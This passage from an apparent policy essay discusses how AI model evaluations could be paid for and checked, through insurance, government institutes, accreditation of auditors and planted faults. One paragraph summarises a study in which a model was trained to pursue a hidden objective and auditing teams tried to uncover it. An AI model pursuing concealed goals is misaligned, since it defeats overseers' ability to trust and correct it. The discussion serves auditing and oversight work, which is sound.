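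Catastrophes cause the same problem on a larger scale. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the fair annual premium is $100 million. But an insurer with only $1 billion of capital cannot lose more than that, so it could break even by charging about $10 million. It would undercut a better-funded insurer while spending less on testing. To prevent this, a government would have to require insurers to hold enough capital to cover the worst cases, and no private insurer has enough for some of them.

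Insurers also need a basis for setting premiums. They have no long record of AI disasters, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie see the global nature of the risk as a serious obstacle that car insurers don't face. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurance markets are slow to develop because insurers have no trusted outside assessments. If so, compulsory insurance would change who hires evaluators but can't simply replace them.

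That would still be an improvement for moderate losses. If the bank's agent sends money to fraudsters a few hundred times a year, an insurer would soon have enough claims to know which evaluators to trust. Some insurers, however, seem to want less exposure to AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when they buy from leading developers.

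### Government tests and re-checks

A government institute that tests models itself doesn't depend on developers' fees. It can also use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that private evaluators shouldn't have. But a minister could cut its budget after an unwelcome finding, or push it to approve a company the government wants to succeed. Public salaries make it hard to hire people whom developers also want. Unless the law gives the institute a right to test, it has to ask the developer for access.

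A public body that only re-checked private evaluators would need fewer experts. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body examine a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints.

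A repeat test will often miss the same rare failure as the first, but Kalkar and colleagues mention a method from forensic science that avoids this. Forensic laboratories sometimes receive test samples among their real cases without knowing which are which. An overseer of AI evaluation could similarly plant faults in models and give them to evaluators. Because the overseer would know about the faults, it could measure the false-pass rate directly.

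Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and they knew something was wrong with the model, which an ordinary evaluator would not know. The result still suggests that an overseer should test evaluators with the access they get in practice.

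An evaluator that finds the faults overseers plant might still miss the kind that training produces by accident. Planted faults also can't be used to test a review of company practices, unless someone forges misleading internal documents.

### The case for letting developers pay

It is reasonable for developers to pay for evaluation, rather than taxpayers or the bank's customers, because developers have the money and create the risk. Kalkar and colleagues agree, but there is disagreement about whether developers should also choose the evaluator.

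Letting the developer choose its evaluator has some advantages. An evaluator that has worked with a developer before knows its systems and can start testing sooner, which matters if it has only a few days. The developer may also be more open with people it trusts. A requirement to hire an auditor can take effect as soon as competent auditors are available, whereas a compulsory fund needs a new public body, rules for assigning work and probably several years of debate. Manufacturers of electrical goods have long paid for their own certification, apparently with tolerable results.

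AI mostly lacks the insurers and follow-up checks that help keep those certifiers honest. A government could make up for some of this without changing who pays, by requiring publication of every completed report, planting faults to test evaluators and fining the careless ones. It could also refuse to buy models without a demanding certificate, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Unlike the legal changes, this would create a certification premium, because a large customer would be paying for safety.

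*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for urgent work on alternative payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but it does not settle on one, even in its eight recommended next steps. In the meantime, it recommends disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and standardising contracts so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor.

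Standard contracts would help evaluators get enough days, access to documents and the right to publish. They would do less to stop a developer from accepting the standard terms and then hiring whichever evaluator has never failed anyone. The British financial regulator can avoid this problem by using its power to appoint the reviewer and bill the firm. A legislature could add the same power to a law like Illinois's without setting up a fund, and limit it to the most dangerous models or to developers whose last audit seemed too lenient.
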